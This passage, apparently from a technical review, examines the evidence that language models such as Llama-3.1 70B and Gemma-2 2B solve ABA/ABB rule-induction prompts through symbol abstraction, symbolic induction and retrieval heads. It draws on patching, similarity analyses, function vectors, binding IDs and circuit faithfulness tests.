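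Softmax raises a related problem because its weights always add up to one, so a head at "ilege" can't signal "no match" by attending to nothing. Altabaa and colleagues let users of the Abstractor replace softmax with other functions for this kind of reason. On a card game that depends on whether cards share features, an earlier relational architecture stayed at 50% accuracy until they removed its softmax. Llama's heads always use softmax, but a head could achieve much the same effect by attending to the beginning-of-sequence token when it finds no match and copying little from it.

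### Why the third item does not simply match itself

A token matches itself best, and in these models a position can attend to itself. The head could therefore give much of its attention to the third item, whose value encodes "third in this line" under either rule.

As the worked example for the Abstractor shows, this would weaken the signal without destroying it. If the third item divides its attention equally between itself and its earlier copy, the output is half "third" and half "first" for ABA, and half "third" and half "second" for ABB. Later layers can still tell the rules apart by the half that differs.

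A head can also learn to avoid the problem. Queries and keys come from different matrices, and a key that encodes both token and place would let the head look for "the same token, in first or second place". This could be why the keys contain so much information about place. Llama-3.1 also rotates its queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so the score of a match can depend on how far back the matching token is. It is unknown which of these methods, if any, the heads use.

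Li and Webb trained a small transformer that used one matrix for queries, keys and values. In such a model, a position's score with itself is the squared length of its vector, and no other vector of the same length can score higher. This should make it hard to keep an item from attending to itself. But when they replaced the model's representation of the third item's role with that of the other role, the model switched to the other rule's answer on every test prompt. A model can therefore form and use a role representation without separate queries and keys, though the experiment doesn't show how this model formed it.

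### A variable or a pointer to a place

A pointer to a position can count as a variable by Yang and colleagues' standards. "Same as the first" stays the same whichever token comes first, and it refers to content stored at another position. Altabaa and colleagues also describe their symbols as pointers. But a variable in the fuller sense represents a role, and it should stay the same when that role appears in a different position. The first two items of ABA and ABB can't test this, because A always comes first and B second.

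Longer rules could show whether the values encode places or roles. Suitable ones include AABA, ABCB and ABCC, the four-item rules Yang and colleagues used to study symbolic induction heads. In the AABA line "iac ^ iac ^ ilege ^ iac", the fourth item matches both the first and the second. If the values encode places, the head will write a blend of "first" and "second". If they encode roles, it will write A, because both earlier copies are A. Producing A from places alone would require two layers of matching. A head in an earlier layer would mark the second "iac" as the same as the first, and a later head would copy that mark instead of the place.

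The third item of the same line, "ilege", is harder to label. It is B because it is the second distinct item, but the third item of an ABCB line is C, and neither has an earlier copy. To label both correctly, the model would have to track how many distinct items the line has contained so far, which neither matching nor position provides.

One version of the Abstractor moves in this direction. It compares each item with a set of learned vectors and uses the result to choose a symbol from a shared library, instead of giving the first item *s₁* and the second *s₂*. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that such symbols can identify an item by something like its syntactic role. But because some information about the item influences which symbol it gets, tokens and relations are less cleanly separated. On their mathematics problems, this version outperformed the standard transformer by more than the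 fixed-position version did. Whether Llama's heads have learned anything comparable would depend on what their values encode at the second item of an AABA line, where place and role differ.

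## Symbolic induction heads: predicting the next variable

Once the early heads have done their part, the last items of the two finished lines, "iac" and "ptest", carry the variable A. But the model makes its prediction at the final "^", eleven tokens after "iac" and five after "ptest". Yang and colleagues propose that heads in the middle layers, the symbolic induction heads, bring the variable to that position:

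1. The query at the final "^" matches the keys at the last item of each finished line, so the head attends to "iac" and "ptest".
2. The values at these two positions encode the variable A but not the tokens.
3. The head averages the values and adds the result to the residual stream at the final "^".

The residual stream at that position now contains the predicted variable, A, but not yet the token "ks". The steps are the same in an ABB prompt, except that the values encode B.

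Unlike symbol abstraction heads, symbolic induction heads should attend to the same places under both rules, and the rule should affect only the values they read. The attention patterns fit this, since the averaged attention from the final position focused on the third items of the finished lines under both ABA and ABB. The weight was larger on "ptest" than on "iac", and Yang and colleagues again suggest in-context learning as the reason. In a prompt with two examples, a preference for nearby tokens would produce the same difference.

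The similarity analysis supports the second and third steps. At the third items, the similarities between the heads' values correlated at 0.69 with the variable pattern and 0.19 with the token pattern. The similarities between their outputs at the final position correlated at 0.69 and 0.03. Because the heads' values come from the third items, they can't fit the variable pattern just by encoding position, as those of the symbol abstraction heads could.

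### Matching on the previous variable or on place

The first step leaves open what the query and the keys have in common. Yang and colleagues tested two possibilities.

One possible mechanism follows the standard induction head, in which the key at each token encodes the token before it. In a symbolic version, the key at "ptest" would encode "the previous item was B", because "yi" is B. The query at the final "^" would encode the same thing, because "ixe" is also B. The head would then attend to whatever followed a B in the finished lines and retrieve its variable.

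A head of this kind can only learn which variable follows which. That is enough for ABA and ABB, but not for a rule like ABAA, where A is followed once by B and once by A. After "ks ^ ixe ^ ks ^", every finished line would support both B and A as the next variable, and the head could not determine which is correct.

The other possibility is that the keys encode each item's position in its line, and the query encodes the position of the next item. The head would then attend to all third items because of their position. This works for ABAA too, since the fourth item is always A.

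ABA and ABB prompts can't separate the two hypotheses. Under both rules the second item is B, so "comes after a B" and "comes third" describe the same items, and the predicted similarity tables are identical. Yang and colleagues therefore used three rules with four items, AABA, ABCB and ABCC, and compared the vectors at the third and fourth items:

| Rule | Variable before the third item | Variable before the fourth item |
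|---|---|---|
| AABA | A | B |
| ABCB | B | C |
| ABCC | B | C |

If the keys encode position, the keys at all third items should resemble each other, as should those at all fourth items. If they encode the previous variable, the key at the fourth item of AABA should instead resemble those at the third items of ABCB and ABCC, because all three items follow a B. The key at the third item of AABA should resemble none of the others.

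The similarities between keys correlated more strongly with the pattern for place (0.73) than with the pattern for the previous variable (0.29). The same was true of the similarities between queries (0.63 and 0.33).

The smaller correlations probably overstate the role of the previous variable, because the two predicted patterns overlap. If the three rules occur equally often, the two patterns correlate at about 0.34. Keys that correlated with the place pattern at 0.73 but encoded nothing about the previous variable would then still correlate with the other pattern at about 0.25, only slightly below the measured 0.29. For the queries, the same calculation gives 0.21, compared with a measured 0.33, so they may encode some information about the previous variable in addition to place.

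The evidence on the queries has a gap. Yang and colleagues describe taking these vectors from the third and fourth items of the finished lines, but the prediction depends on the query at the final "^". It is reasonable to expect that query to encode place too, but it is at a separator and serves a different function.

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) offer causal evidence on whether a model favours the examples most similar to the query example. They studied Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, on five tasks such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. In these prompts too, the last position attends to the output of each finished example. They replaced either the keys or the queries behind this attention with those from other prompts for the same task, so that the keys and queries no longer came from the same prompt.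 If the model had been favouring similar examples, the swap should have lowered accuracy, but accuracy hardly changed on any task, with three examples or with ten.

This rules out matching on the particular words, at least for those tasks. It doesn't show whether the match uses place or the previous variable, because swapping between two prompts for the same task changes neither. Bakalova and colleagues also note that the match could be very simple. In their prompts every output follows the same separator, so a head could find the outputs just by attending to tokens that follow it. This wouldn't be enough in the ABA prompt, where "^" comes before both the second and third items.

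### Induction or lookup

If the heads match on place, they may not be performing induction over variables at all. Yang and colleagues use "induction" broadly to mean predicting what comes next from the transitions seen in the prompt, including transitions that depend on several earlier items. Matching on place doesn't use transitions, because the head predicts the last item of a line from the last items of other lines, regardless of what came before them.

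*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026), a later study of the same heads, describes the task as "essentially a 3-column table with a copy operation". On that description, a symbolic induction head attends to the entries in the third column and outputs their average. It attends by position, and in that respect it is closer to the previous-token head of a standard induction circuit than to the induction head.

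The name is still defensible, because the entries in the column are variables. The model can use an average of two A's to complete a new line, whereas an average of "iac" and "ptest" wouldn't help with a line that contains neither. Most people also use "induction" to mean drawing a conclusion about a new case from several earlier ones. But this kind of induction depends on the examples being aligned.

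Prompts that mix two rules could show whether the heads are limited in this way. Suppose half of the finished lines follow ABAB and half follow ABBA, and the last line begins "ks ^ ixe ^ ks ^". The answer should be "ixe", because the lines with A in third place all end in B. A head that attends to the fourth item in each finished line would attend to as many A's as B's, so its average would favour neither. A head that matches on the previous variable would attend to items that follow an A, and in these lines every such item is B. If a model solves prompts like this, some part of it must be doing more than looking up the item in the same position in earlier lines.

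### Few of them are standard induction heads

Olsson and colleagues had suggested that a standard induction head might behave more abstractly when its input is abstract, so symbolic induction heads might be standard induction heads operating on variables. To test this, Yang and colleagues scored every head in Llama-3.1 70B on prefix matching, the attention pattern of a standard induction head, using a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens. Across heads, the correlation between this score and the causal mediation score for symbolic induction was only 0.11.

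A head that did both jobs would score highly on both measures, so Olsson and colleagues' suggestion can't be right for most of these heads. The place hypothesis also predicts a weak correlation, because the random sequence has no lines, and so a head that matches on an item's place in its line has no places to match.

The correlation doesn't establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the two kinds of head form disjoint sets. Only a small share of the model's heads passed the patching test, and a few of these could score highly on both measures without raising the correlation much.

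### Function vectors

The symbolic induction heads correspond much more closely to a group of heads that researchers had already found in other tasks. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for where a model represents the task that its examples demonstrate. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", for example, a model has to work out that the task is to give the opposite. They found that a few heads output a vector that represents the task, which they called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activity makes it perform the task without any examples.

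To find these heads, they first averaged each head's output at the last position over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers, so that "hot" might go with "short" and the examples no longer showed what the task was. Finally, they ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose:

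```
effect of a head = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head output = task average)
                   − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)
function vector  = sum of the task averages of the heads with the largest effects
```

A head's average indirect effect is this effect averaged over many prompts and tasks. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues summed the outputs of the ten heads with the largest averages. Adding the resulting vector raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% across six tasks. In Llama 2 70B, a vector built the same way raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vector worked best when added in the early and middle layers and had little effect in the late ones, which suggests that it triggers a computation in later layers instead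 of supplying the answer directly.

The heads behind function vectors mostly attend to the outputs of the finished examples, as symbolic induction heads do. Todd and colleagues noticed that this pattern looks like that of an induction head, but they also saw that some of the heads didn't behave like induction heads on other repeated text.

Yang and colleagues computed the average indirect effect on ABA and ABB prompts, using 50 of each and shuffling the third items between lines. They did this once by replacing head outputs at the final position, as Todd and colleagues had done, and once at the third items. They then compared the results with each head's causal mediation scores:

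| Function-vector score measured at | Correlation with symbol abstraction score | Correlation with symbolic induction score |
|---|---|---|
| Third items | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Final position | 0.06 | 0.86 |

They conclude that symbolic induction heads are essentially the same as the heads that produce function vectors. In their reading, symbol abstraction heads compute a function vector for each example, and symbolic induction heads combine these into one at the final position. They add that this agrees with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that heads which produce function vectors often start out as induction heads during training.

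The two scores measure similar things on the same task, which makes their correlation of 0.86 less surprising. Both are computed by replacing a head's output at the final position and checking whether the answer moves towards the one that a rule requires. Both also remove the influence of particular tokens, one by averaging over many prompts and the other by using pairs of prompts with the same answer. A head that outputs the rule in a form that doesn't depend on the tokens will therefore score high on both. The correlation doesn't establish whether the heads that handle ABA also handle antonyms or translations.

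The comparison also reveals an ambiguity in the hypothesis. A function vector represents a whole task, such as "end with the first item", while a symbolic induction head is supposed to output a single variable, such as A. The rules that Yang and colleagues used can't distinguish the two, because each rule of a given length ends in a different variable. ABA ends in A and ABB in B, while AABA ends in A, ABCB in B and ABCC in C. Comparing AABA with ABBA would test which one the heads represent, because the rules differ but both end in A. The heads should produce much the same output for both rules if they predict the next variable, but not if they represent the whole rule.

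### Combining the examples

Bakalova and colleagues found a similar two-step process in Gemma-2 2B. Most of the function-vector heads they identified for their tasks carried information from the finished examples' outputs to the last position. Accuracy held when they replaced this information with the corresponding activations from other examples of the same task. On four of the five tasks, accuracy largely collapsed when the replacements came from examples whose outputs didn't match their inputs, so these connections carry the relation between input and output rather than the specific words. On the fifth task, naming an athlete's sport, pairing athletes with the wrong sports had little effect on accuracy.

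Their results also don't fully fit the idea that the model computes a separate function vector for each example and then averages them. They blocked every connection between examples, so that the model had to process each one separately before combining them. On three tasks it kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy, but on capitalising words and naming capitals it kept less than 60%. With ten examples, restoring some of these connections brought it back to at least 90% on all five tasks.

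The connections mattered most when some of the examples were ambiguous. A verb like "put" has the same form in the present and the past, so it fits both a past-tense task and a copying task. With seven such verbs among ten examples, the full model reached 95% accuracy. When it could only process the examples separately and then combine them, accuracy dropped to 56%, mostly because it copied the verb. The model's representations of the clear examples seemed to incorporate information about the ambiguous ones before the model combined them all. Bakalova and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations at the clear examples with activations from a prompt that contained only clear examples. Accuracy fell sharply, although the replacements represented the right task.

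Simply averaging independent examples would not produce this effect. The effect may be smaller in ABA prompts, where no example is ambiguous. But the heads could be attending more to the second line's third item partly because information passes from the first line to the second.

A model can also apply a rule without symbolic induction heads. The small transformers that Li and Webb trained saw only one finished example per prompt, and they developed symbol abstraction heads but neither symbolic induction heads nor retrieval heads. Instead, the residual stream at the final position held the two tokens of the query example in separate subspaces, one for each role. Across the layers, a rotation that depended on the rule moved the correct token into the subspace from which the model reads its output. Li and Webb inferred this from the geometry of the activations and from classifiers trained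 on them, without intervening on the rotation itself. The models may not have developed heads for combining examples because each prompt had only one finished example.

### Injecting the prediction

If symbolic induction heads output a function vector, injecting that vector should make the heads unnecessary. Wessel tested this in Gemma 2-2B. For each rule, she ran the model on prompts with ten examples and averaged the final-position output of each of the 29 heads that had passed the patching test. The sum of these averages is the rule's function vector. She then gave the model prompts containing only an unfinished line, such as "ks ^ ixe ^", and added the vector to the residual stream at the final "^", just before layer 12 of 26.

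Without examples, such a line has no correct answer. Accuracy here means how often the model gave the answer that the injected rule requires. Wessel also repeated the injection with either the seven symbolic induction heads or the nine retrieval heads switched off at the final position:

| Condition | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector | 86% | 89% |
| Function vector, symbolic induction heads removed | 65% | 89% |
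| Function vector, retrieval heads removed | 13% | 29% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0% | 0.5% |

The same unfinished line led to "ks" with one vector and "ixe" with the other, so the vector determined the rule. Turning the rule into a token still required the retrieval heads. Removing the seven symbolic induction heads did no harm under ABB, so general damage from removing heads probably doesn't explain the drop.

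The vector only roughly represents the symbolic induction heads' output, though. At most seven of the 29 heads used to build it are symbolic induction heads, and Wessel had to multiply it by 25. At its original strength, it raised ABA accuracy only to 2%. At ten times that strength, accuracy reached 55%, but at a hundred times it fell back to about 22%. When she instead copied the outputs of the seven heads from a prompt with ten examples, accuracy on prompts without examples reached 31% for ABA and 42% for ABB. The heads' own output therefore pushes the model towards the rule, but less strongly than the enlarged vector does.

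The difference between the two rules is harder to explain. If the vector replaces the output of the symbolic induction heads, removing those heads should make no difference under either rule. Removing them makes no difference on ABB, but ABA loses 21 percentage points. Wessel describes the vector as a full substitute for the heads on ABB and a partial one on ABA, but this doesn't explain what the heads add on ABA. They can't be collecting variables from finished lines, because the prompt has none.

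The symbolic induction heads could be responding to the vector itself. The five strongest in Gemma 2-2B are in layers 12 to 17, so they all run after the injection and can read the vector at the final position. They might strengthen the signal for A before the retrieval heads use it. Some might also help with retrieval. In Qwen 3-4B, which Wessel also studied, one head ranks among the top five for both symbolic induction and retrieval when the prompt has four or ten examples.

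Neither possibility explains why ABB is unaffected. Different heads may matter for different rules, since the heads' symbolic induction scores for ABA and ABB correlate at only 0.54 in Llama-3.1 70B. ABB may also be easier. Its answer is the item immediately before the final "^", and the model gave that answer 11% of the time without any vector, compared with 1% for ABA. Removing the heads could then weaken the preference for the right answer under both rules but change the answer only under ABA, where the preference was already weaker. Accuracy wouldn't show this loss under ABB, but comparing the difference between the logits of "ks" and "ixe" before and after removing the heads would.

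## Retrieval heads: from the variable back to a token

After the middle layers, the residual stream at the final "^" contains the prediction that the next item is A. But the model has to output a token, and in the last line A stands for "ks". Yang and colleagues propose that retrieval heads in the late layers make this conversion:

1. The query at the final "^" encodes the predicted variable, A.
2. The keys at "ks" and "ixe" encode the variables attached to these tokens, A and B. The query matches the key at "ks".
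3. The value at "ks" encodes the token itself. The head copies it to the final position, and the model outputs "ks".

This reverses what symbol abstraction heads do. They match on tokens and copy variables, whereas retrieval heads match on variables and copy tokens.

The only difference in an ABB prompt is that the query encodes B and the head fetches "ixe", so the same heads should serve both rules. As expected, the heads' retrieval scores for ABA and ABB correlate at 0.83, compared with 0.49 for symbol abstraction and 0.54 for symbolic induction. A head that always copied the first item of the line would instead have a positive score under ABA and a negative one under ABB.

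### Following a pointer

Yang and colleagues compare this step to following a pointer in a computer's memory. Suppose memory cell 2041 contains the word "ks" and a program stores the number 2041. The program gets the word by reading cell 2041. Programmers call this dereferencing, a term Yang and colleagues used in an early version of their paper. If someone replaces "ks" with "ixe", the program still stores 2041 but now fetches "ixe". In the ABA task, the variable A acts as the address, and swapping the two items of the last line changes what the model finds there.

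The comparison with a memory address is imperfect because an address is unique, whereas five tokens carry A at the end of the ABA prompt: "iac" twice, "ptest" twice and "ks" once. A head that matched on A alone would attend to all five equally, so its output would be 40% "iac", 40% "ptest" and 20% "ks".

Something must therefore direct the head to the last line. The query might encode "in this line" as well as A, or the head might attend more to nearby tokens, which would work here because "ks" is three tokens back and the closest "ptest" is five. Yang and colleagues compared only the keys within the last line, so their analysis can't show how the head distinguishes between lines.

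### What the heads attend to and match on

The attention patterns fit the proposal. The heads attended from the final position to the first item of the last line under ABA and to the second item under ABB. The average weight on the correct item was again modest, apparently around 0.3 at most.

The similarity analysis shows what the vectors behind this attention contain:

| Vector | Measured at | Correlation with variable pattern | Correlation with token pattern |
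|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | final position | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Keys | both items of the last line | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Values | both items of the last line | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Outputs | final position | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The queries fit the variable pattern and the values fit the token pattern, as the hypothesis predicts. As with the symbol abstraction heads, shared tokens are rare, which lowers the token correlations for both queries and values. But the values still have a token correlation of 0.55, so rarity alone doesn't explain why the correlation is only 0.06 for the queries.

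The keys are weaker evidence because, like those of the symbol abstraction heads, they could fit the variable pattern just by encoding position in the line. The queries don't have this problem because they all come from the same position, the final "^".

### Carrying the answer and looking it up

Yang and colleagues used the token condition to identify the retrieval heads. A positive score in this condition shows that a head's output depends on which token is the answer, but not how the head got that token.

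For example, a head might pass the test by reading "ks" from the residual stream at the final position, where an earlier head had already put it, and strengthening it. Or it might pass by attending to the wrong item and lowering that item's logit. The attention patterns count against both explanations, since the first kind of head would attend to the final "^" and the second, under ABA, to "ixe".

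A third possibility is that the query already encodes "ks" and the head finds "ks" by matching one token with another. Such a head would attend to the same place and copy the same token as a head that follows a pointer, so attention can't distinguish the two. Their queries would differ, so the pointer interpretation depends on the finding that queries are similar when the next variable is the same, and hardly similar at all when only the answer is the same.

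That finding is a correlation, but Wessel has causal evidence that the model needs retrieval heads to turn a rule into a token. With an injected function vector, removing these heads cut ABA accuracy from 86% to 13%. In another experiment on Gemma 2-2B, she copied the outputs of the nine retrieval heads from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with only the same unfinished line. This raised ABA accuracy from 1% to just 18%. When she also copied the outputs of the seven symbolic induction heads, accuracy reached 56%.

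Wessel takes the low figure as evidence against the idea that the retrieval heads simply inject the answer. It could also mean that the nine heads do only part of the retrieval. Once the variable is present, other heads too weak to pass the patching test might fetch the token too. This would help explain why accuracy was so much higher when she copied the symbolic induction heads' outputs as well.

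Retrieval alone is also not enough when the answer doesn't appear in the last line. Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 70B letter-string problems, such as completing "[w x y]" after seeing "[i j k]" become "[i j l]". The answer needs "z", the letter after "y", so the model can't just copy "y". In these problems, patching the MLPs had an effect mostly in layers after the retrieval heads. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model first retrieves the letter and then uses the later MLPs to change it.

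### Binding IDs

The query can find "ks" only if the model has already bound A to it by adding the variable to the residual stream at that token. Yang and colleagues assume this but do not test it. The idea comes from Feng and Steinhardt's *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023).

Feng and Steinhardt gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in France's capital and Bob lives in Thailand's, and asked which city one of them lives in. To answer "Bangkok" for Bob, the model has to keep track of which person goes with which country. They proposed that it gives each pair an abstract label, a binding ID, and adds a vector for this label to both members:

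```
activation at entity k    = vector for the entity    + b_E(k)
activation at attribute k = vector for the attribute + b_A(k)
```

Here *k* is 0 for Alice and France and 1 for Bob and Thailand. The vectors *b_E*(0) and *b_A*(0) can differ, but the model treats them as a pair. When asked about Bob, the model looks for the attribute whose binding ID matches Bob's.

To test this, they estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging the activations at the second country over many texts and subtracting the average at the first. The particular countries cancel out, which leaves roughly *b_A*(1) − *b_A*(0). Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the labels without changing the countries, so the model should place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the labels on the people should have the same effect, and swapping both should restore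 the original answers.

In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, the results closely matched these predictions. The figures show how often the model preferred the answer that the original text supports:

| Labels swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The measure compares only the answers in the text, so a model that had lost the information about the pairs would score about 50%. A score near zero means the model consistently chose the other person's city. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

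The labels don't simply reflect where the words are in the text. Feng and Steinhardt changed the position information that attention uses so that the two people's activations appeared to have swapped places, and the answers hardly changed. The differences between label vectors also transferred between tasks. In texts with three pairs, differences taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the capitals task's own differences and 33% for chance. But in one question-answering task, they found that the model used another mechanism, which they call direct binding.

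A binding ID marks which pair a word belongs to, so Alice and France share one. Yang and colleagues' variables instead distinguish the members of a line from each other and recur in every line. In the ABA prompt, the closest equivalent of a binding ID would be a label for the last line, shared by "ks" and "ixe". A retrieval head might need both the variable and this label, because five tokens have the variable A and two have the label, but only "ks" has both.

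Feng and Steinhardt's swap would be easy to adapt. One could estimate the difference between A and B at the first two items of a line, add it at "ks" and subtract it at "ixe". If retrieval uses these marks, the answer to the ABA prompt should change to "ixe". Li and Webb have tested for binding IDs, but only in small networks they trained from scratch on a separate task.

### Lookup by position, content or direct pointer

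Later studies of other tasks have examined the lookup itself. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. They describe a "lookback", in which the model places two copies of a reference in the residual stream. One copy, the address, sits beside information the model may need later. The other, the pointer, sits at the position where the model will need that information. Attention then matches the two.

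In these stories, the reference for a drink is an ordering ID, which marks whether the drink came first or second. Suppose the original story mentions beer and then coffee, and the correct answer is "coffee". A second story has different drinks, and its correct answer, "tea", comes first. Prakash and colleagues patched the residual stream at the final position from the second story into the original. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, patching any layer from 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The patched vector must have encoded something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. Patching layers after 56 changed the answer to "tea", so by then the vector contained the token.

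This is stronger evidence for a pointer than the similarity analysis, because one intervention shows both the pointer and the later arrival of the token. The order also matches the ABA results, where the variable affects the final position before the token does. But a lookback copies one reference to two places, which explains why the copies match. In the ABA task, the A at the final "^" and the A at "ks" probably have separate origins, so they are not guaranteed to match.

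Order is also not the only basis for lookup. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models, including the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1 70B, and designed prompts to separate three possibilities. Their original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. They patched the final position with an activation from another text, in which Ann is second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The answer depends on what the activation encodes:

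| Kind of lookup | What the activation encodes | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the pair containing Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a direct pointer to "pie" | pie |

With 20 groups of items in the text, Gemma-2 2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. For the middle groups, position explained only about 20% of its answers, and many of the other answers were items from neighbouring groups. The model compensated with the other two mechanisms. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated the positional test on this model and found the same weakness in the middle.

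The reflexive pointer is hard to distinguish from the answer itself, because both make the model answer "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original. When they patched the second text's activation into the original at the layer just before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod", presumably because the word the pointer referred to was not there. When they patched one layer later, the model answered "cod", because the activation now contained the word itself.

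The token condition for ABA has the same ambiguity, because "ks" and "ixe" occur in both prompts. A direct pointer to "ixe" would change the answer in the same way as "ixe" itself. Patching from a prompt whose last line contains two different items would help distinguish the pointer from the token.

Position fits the retrieval heads best of the three mechanisms. Lexical lookup would have to find "ks" through its partner "ixe", but "ks" comes first and its residual stream can't contain anything about a later token. A reflexive pointer could work, because the position of "ixe" could store a pointer to "ks". But such a pointer is specific to its token, so queries with the same answer should resemble each other, and the correlation of 0.06 is little evidence that they do.

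The ABA prompt is also an easy case for positional lookup. The last line has only two items and comes at the end of the prompt, where positional lookup works well. A harder test would use lines of ten different items followed by a repeat of the fifth. If the heads rely on position, the model should sometimes answer with the fourth or sixth item, and it may need another mechanism to avoid these mistakes.

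The most direct way to find out what the heads match on would be to change the queries and keys. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) does this for questions such as which box contains the jam. It separates the part of the match that depends on order from the part that depends on the word "jam". Altering both parts shifted attention more than altering either alone, so a single head's match can combine position and content. The same method could show whether retrieval heads in the ABA task match on A, the last line, or both.

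### The other retrieval heads

Research on long texts uses "retrieval head" to mean something else. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) introduced the term for heads that copy information from anywhere in a long prompt. To find them, researchers hide a short passage, the "needle", in a large amount of irrelevant text and ask the model a question about it. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains, a head counts as retrieving a token if the model outputs that token while the head gives it more attention than any other token. The head's score depends on how much of the needle it retrieves.

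This definition covers where a head attends and what the model outputs, but it doesn't require the query to encode a variable. A head could score well by matching words in the question with words near the needle, but that wouldn't help it find "ks". Some heads may do both, since both involve copying a token from earlier in the prompt. Yang and colleagues did not compare their retrieval heads with the long-context kind.

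## How far the circuit holds across ablations, models, tasks and numbers of examples

Patching finds heads whose output can change the model's answer, but the model might still answer correctly without them if other heads can perform the same function. Yang and colleagues tested this by removing heads from Llama-3.1 70B and checking whether it could still complete ABA and ABB prompts.

### Removing the heads

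The researchers tested each type of head separately. For symbol abstraction, they ranked all 5,120 heads by causal mediation score and removed the top head, then the top two, and so on until none were left. At each step they measured the probability of the correct answer on 40 prompts not used for patching. New prompts matter because quirks of the patching prompts can affect a head's rank.

Removing enough heads of any kind will damage a model, so the researchers ran two comparisons. In one, they removed the lowest-scoring head in the same layer instead of each head on the list. In the other, they removed the same number of heads at random, and repeated this ten times.

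For all three types of head, the probability of the correct answer fell rapidly to zero as the top-ranked heads were ablated. In both comparisons, it reached zero only after almost every head was ablated.

A fall to zero means that the model stopped giving either "ks" or "ixe". If it had lost the rule but still chose between them, it would be right about half the time across the two rules. The fall makes sense for the retrieval heads, because without them nothing fetches an item from the last line. It is less obvious why ablating the symbol abstraction heads would have the same effect, but losing the rule may be enough, since Gemma 2-2B rarely repeated either item when Wessel gave it an unfinished line without any examples. But general damage to the model would also push the probability to zero.

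The comparisons only partly rule out general damage. Some of the lowest-scoring heads have negative scores, so they may work against the correct answer, and removing them could help. The random baseline avoids this problem. But neither comparison shows whether the top-ranked heads matter only for this task or for text in general. Testing the model on an unrelated task with those heads removed would help to show this. Yang and colleagues also don't report what they put in place of the removed outputs. Replacing them with zeros can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, while using each head's average output usually disturbs those layers less.

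A comparison on the intact model links the heads to success. Yang and colleagues measured how closely the similarities between head outputs followed the variable pattern on prompts the model got right and on prompts it got wrong. For symbolic induction heads, the correlation was 0.63 on correct prompts and 0.49 on errors. For symbol abstraction heads, it was 0.52 and 0.47. When the model fails, the variable tends to be less distinct at the final position but almost as distinct as usual in the finished lines.

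### Necessary and sufficient

Yang and colleagues conclude that all three types of head are "both sufficient and necessary to perform the rule induction task". The ablations support the claim that the heads are necessary, with the reservations above. To show that they are sufficient, Yang and colleagues rely on the patching experiments, in which changing the heads' outputs changed the answer as predicted. But the rest of the model was running normally in those experiments, so the results don't show that the heads can perform the task on their own.

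Research on circuits usually sets a higher bar. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes the standard pair of tests: run the circuit alone to see whether it is sufficient, and run the rest of the model without it to see whether it is necessary. Running a circuit alone means replacing the output of every component outside it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses each component's average activation over a dataset as the replacement, and scores a circuit with two ratios:

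```
faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (whole model − everything ablated)
completeness = (circuit ablated − everything ablated) / (whole model − everything ablated)
```

Each term is the model's average performance in that condition. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it does as well as the whole model, and a completeness of 0, because the model without it does no better than the fully ablated model. In an invented example, the whole model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95, and the fully ablated model gives it 0.05. If the circuit alone reaches 0.50, its faithfulness is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. If the model without the circuit reaches 0.14, the circuit's completeness is 0.09 / 0.90 = 0.1.

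The cumulative ablation resembles the completeness test, applied to one type of head at a time. Yang and colleagues did not run the faithfulness test, which would have required keeping the heads that passed the patching test, replacing the outputs of the thousands of others, and checking whether the model could still complete both rules. The result would also need a baseline. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, for example, compared each of its circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size.

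It is hard to predict whether the heads would pass. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) ran this kind of test on prompts with symbols or rare words as labels and found that 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the correct label. An enlarged set of 189 heads did better than the intact model, while random sets did about as badly as no heads. Judging by the axis of a published chart, no more than about 35 heads of each type passed the patching test in Llama-3.1 70B, or roughly a hundred in total. These might be enough, or they might also need many more heads that patching can't detect because those heads do the same thing under both rules.

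The harm caused by removing a few heads doesn't show that those heads are sufficient alone, either. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models represent the difference between living and non-living things. Ablating 20 connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model, yet the circuits that could reproduce the behaviour alone were often large and spread out. Standard induction is a simpler case. Barez and colleagues point out that the induction head isn't sufficient alone, but in a two-layer model it is sufficient together with the previous-token head.

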